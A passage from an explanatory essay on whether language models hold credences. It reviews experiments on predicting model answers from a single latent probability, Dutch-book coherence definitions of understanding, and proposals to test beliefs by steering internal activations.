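Smolin and Wilder did not treat any single answer as the model's belief. They asked for 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three subjects: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average. The responses included probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets.

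They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, underlies all of a model's responses to a case. The probabilities the model states vary randomly around z. The log-odds of choosing one of two actions increase linearly with the log-odds of z, and the slope and intercept can differ between types of decision. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

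For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming two numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The predictions were much worse for less capable models.

A single belief can still produce responses that appear to conflict. A model might say that an event is 60% likely but refuse to bet on it at odds of 2 to 1, which a person with that credence should accept. Smolin and Wilder found that such conflicts were much less common in the most capable models. The weaker models' responses sometimes seemed to reflect the same number on a different scale for each type of question. Such a model's answers would be incoherent, yet an interpretationist could predict its behavior by attributing beliefs to it.

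However, the test considers only one event in each case, so it doesn't show whether the values of z for related events are coherent. A simple risk calculator would also do very well on it. If the calculator computed a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, and used the result to answer all 16 questions, a single number would predict its answers perfectly. Some interpretationists might accept that the calculator has a very limited belief, but anyone who doesn't will have to require more for belief than accurate predictions.

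### Coherence without belief

If coherence were enough for belief, very simple programs would have beliefs. A program that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question and to its negation satisfies the negation rule, whatever the questions are about. A program that gives every possible outcome an equal probability is fully coherent, even though it uses no information about which outcome is more likely. Both would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy.

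A second program could make a model's probabilities coherent by moving them to the nearest coherent set before anyone sees them, without changing the model. If the model places bets without the second program, it will still use its original probabilities. If every decision goes through both programs, it makes more sense to attribute the coherent credences to the whole system, but only if the system acts on them.

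Dragonevskiy tried this kind of correction on 206 pairs of claims. The correction raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims paired with their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for claims paired with rewordings. In both cases, the corrected answers were coherent by construction.

A model that is coherent only when it sees all the questions together, as GPT-OSS-120B nearly was with stock returns, is a harder case. It makes its answers fit together without outside help, so it must be able to apply the rules. But it may have worked out the probabilities only when it saw the list. Researchers could test whether its answers to the full list predict its decisions in separate sessions. If they do, it would be more plausible that the model has lasting credences and reports them poorly when it sees one question at a time.

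Coherence is also a poor way to identify beliefs inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties of sentences besides truth, such as being "believed by most Westerners", obey the same rules as truth or come close. A probe could find a perfectly coherent representation of most Westerners' beliefs in a model that doesn't share them.

### Defining understanding by Dutch books

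Dragonevskiy proposes to define understanding in terms of coherence. The proposal draws on inferential-role semantics, the view that the meaning of an expression depends on the inferences it allows. For example, someone who understands "higher than" can infer from "A is higher than B" and "B is higher than C" that A is higher than C.

By this definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if a bettor who combines at most k logically related claims can't guarantee a profit above ε. With k = 2, the bettor can use a claim and its negation, or two wordings of the same claim. With k = 3, the bettor can also use the three claims about A, B and C. Because k is limited, a computer can check whether a model meets the definition in reasonable time. The definition also gives a separate result for each word.

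Qwen2.5-7B had a median profit of 0.000 on claims about capital cities and 0.428 on claims about which of two mountains is higher. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model understands "capital of" but not "higher than". But as Dragonevskiy also notes, the model was least coherent on relations it didn't know for sure, so it may not know how high the mountains are. A person who has never heard of either mountain can still understand what "higher than" means, so the score doesn't seem to distinguish knowledge of words from knowledge of facts.

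The program that always answers 0.5 is a more serious problem. No bettor can make a sure profit from it on any of the pairs and triples just described, so by this definition it understands every word in them perfectly. Dragonevskiy accepts that answering 0.5 to everything is coherent and that bettors can't exploit a coherent flat-earther. The proposal relies on other measures, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, to give the credences some content, but those measures then establish much of what the definition was supposed to establish.

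Dragonevskiy's training experiments illustrate the problem. The first penalized a small Qwen model for the bettor's profit as well as for the model's errors on factual questions. The median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four training runs failed. The failed models either gave every claim a probability of about 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

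A second experiment added a Brier penalty on claims with known answers. The median profit fell to 0.0015, and accuracy on new factual questions was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the bettor. Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. Coherence and knowledge can therefore improve together, but the knowledge came from the claims with known answers.

### Credences as the best explanation

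Keeling and Street instead treat credences as real mental states, and would attribute them to a model only if those states best explain what it can do. A model's reports of confidence are weak evidence that it has credences, because it has learned to imitate people who talk about how confident they are.

Keeling and Street give the example of a model that moves through a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout correctly. The model may have credences, or degrees of confidence, about where things are, or it may rely on statistical patterns in text that happen to produce the right descriptions. Keeling and Street think it takes more evidence to show that credences are the better explanation.

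In 2024 Keeling and Street considered it plausible that language models have credences but found the evidence inconclusive. They gave some weight to the success of probes, which shows that a model's activations contain information about whether statements are true. But that information might not take the form of belief. In principle, it could come from desires, if the model tended to want true statements to be true. Even if the model does represent truth, the representation might not come in degrees, and a credence is a numerical degree of belief.

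Smolin and Wilder's results have since strengthened the case. They fitted their statistical model on two of their subjects and two ways of describing a decision, such as a probability threshold and a bet, then used it to predict decisions in the third subject, described in a third way. For the most capable AI models, it explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in those decisions. The predictions probably wouldn't have carried over so well if the AI models had merely learned a separate habit for each kind of question.

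These results still don't show what inside the model produces the answers. The coherent probabilities that researchers recovered from Gemma's embeddings don't show this either, because a model can contain information that it never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing a representation directly to test whether the model uses it. In one of their examples, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Researchers then move its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

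A similar experiment could test for credences. Researchers could slightly raise a model's internal probability that candidate A will win, then check whether its stated probability, bets and decisions change to match. If its probabilities for candidates B and C also fell, the same internal state would explain both how the model acts and why its answers are coherent.
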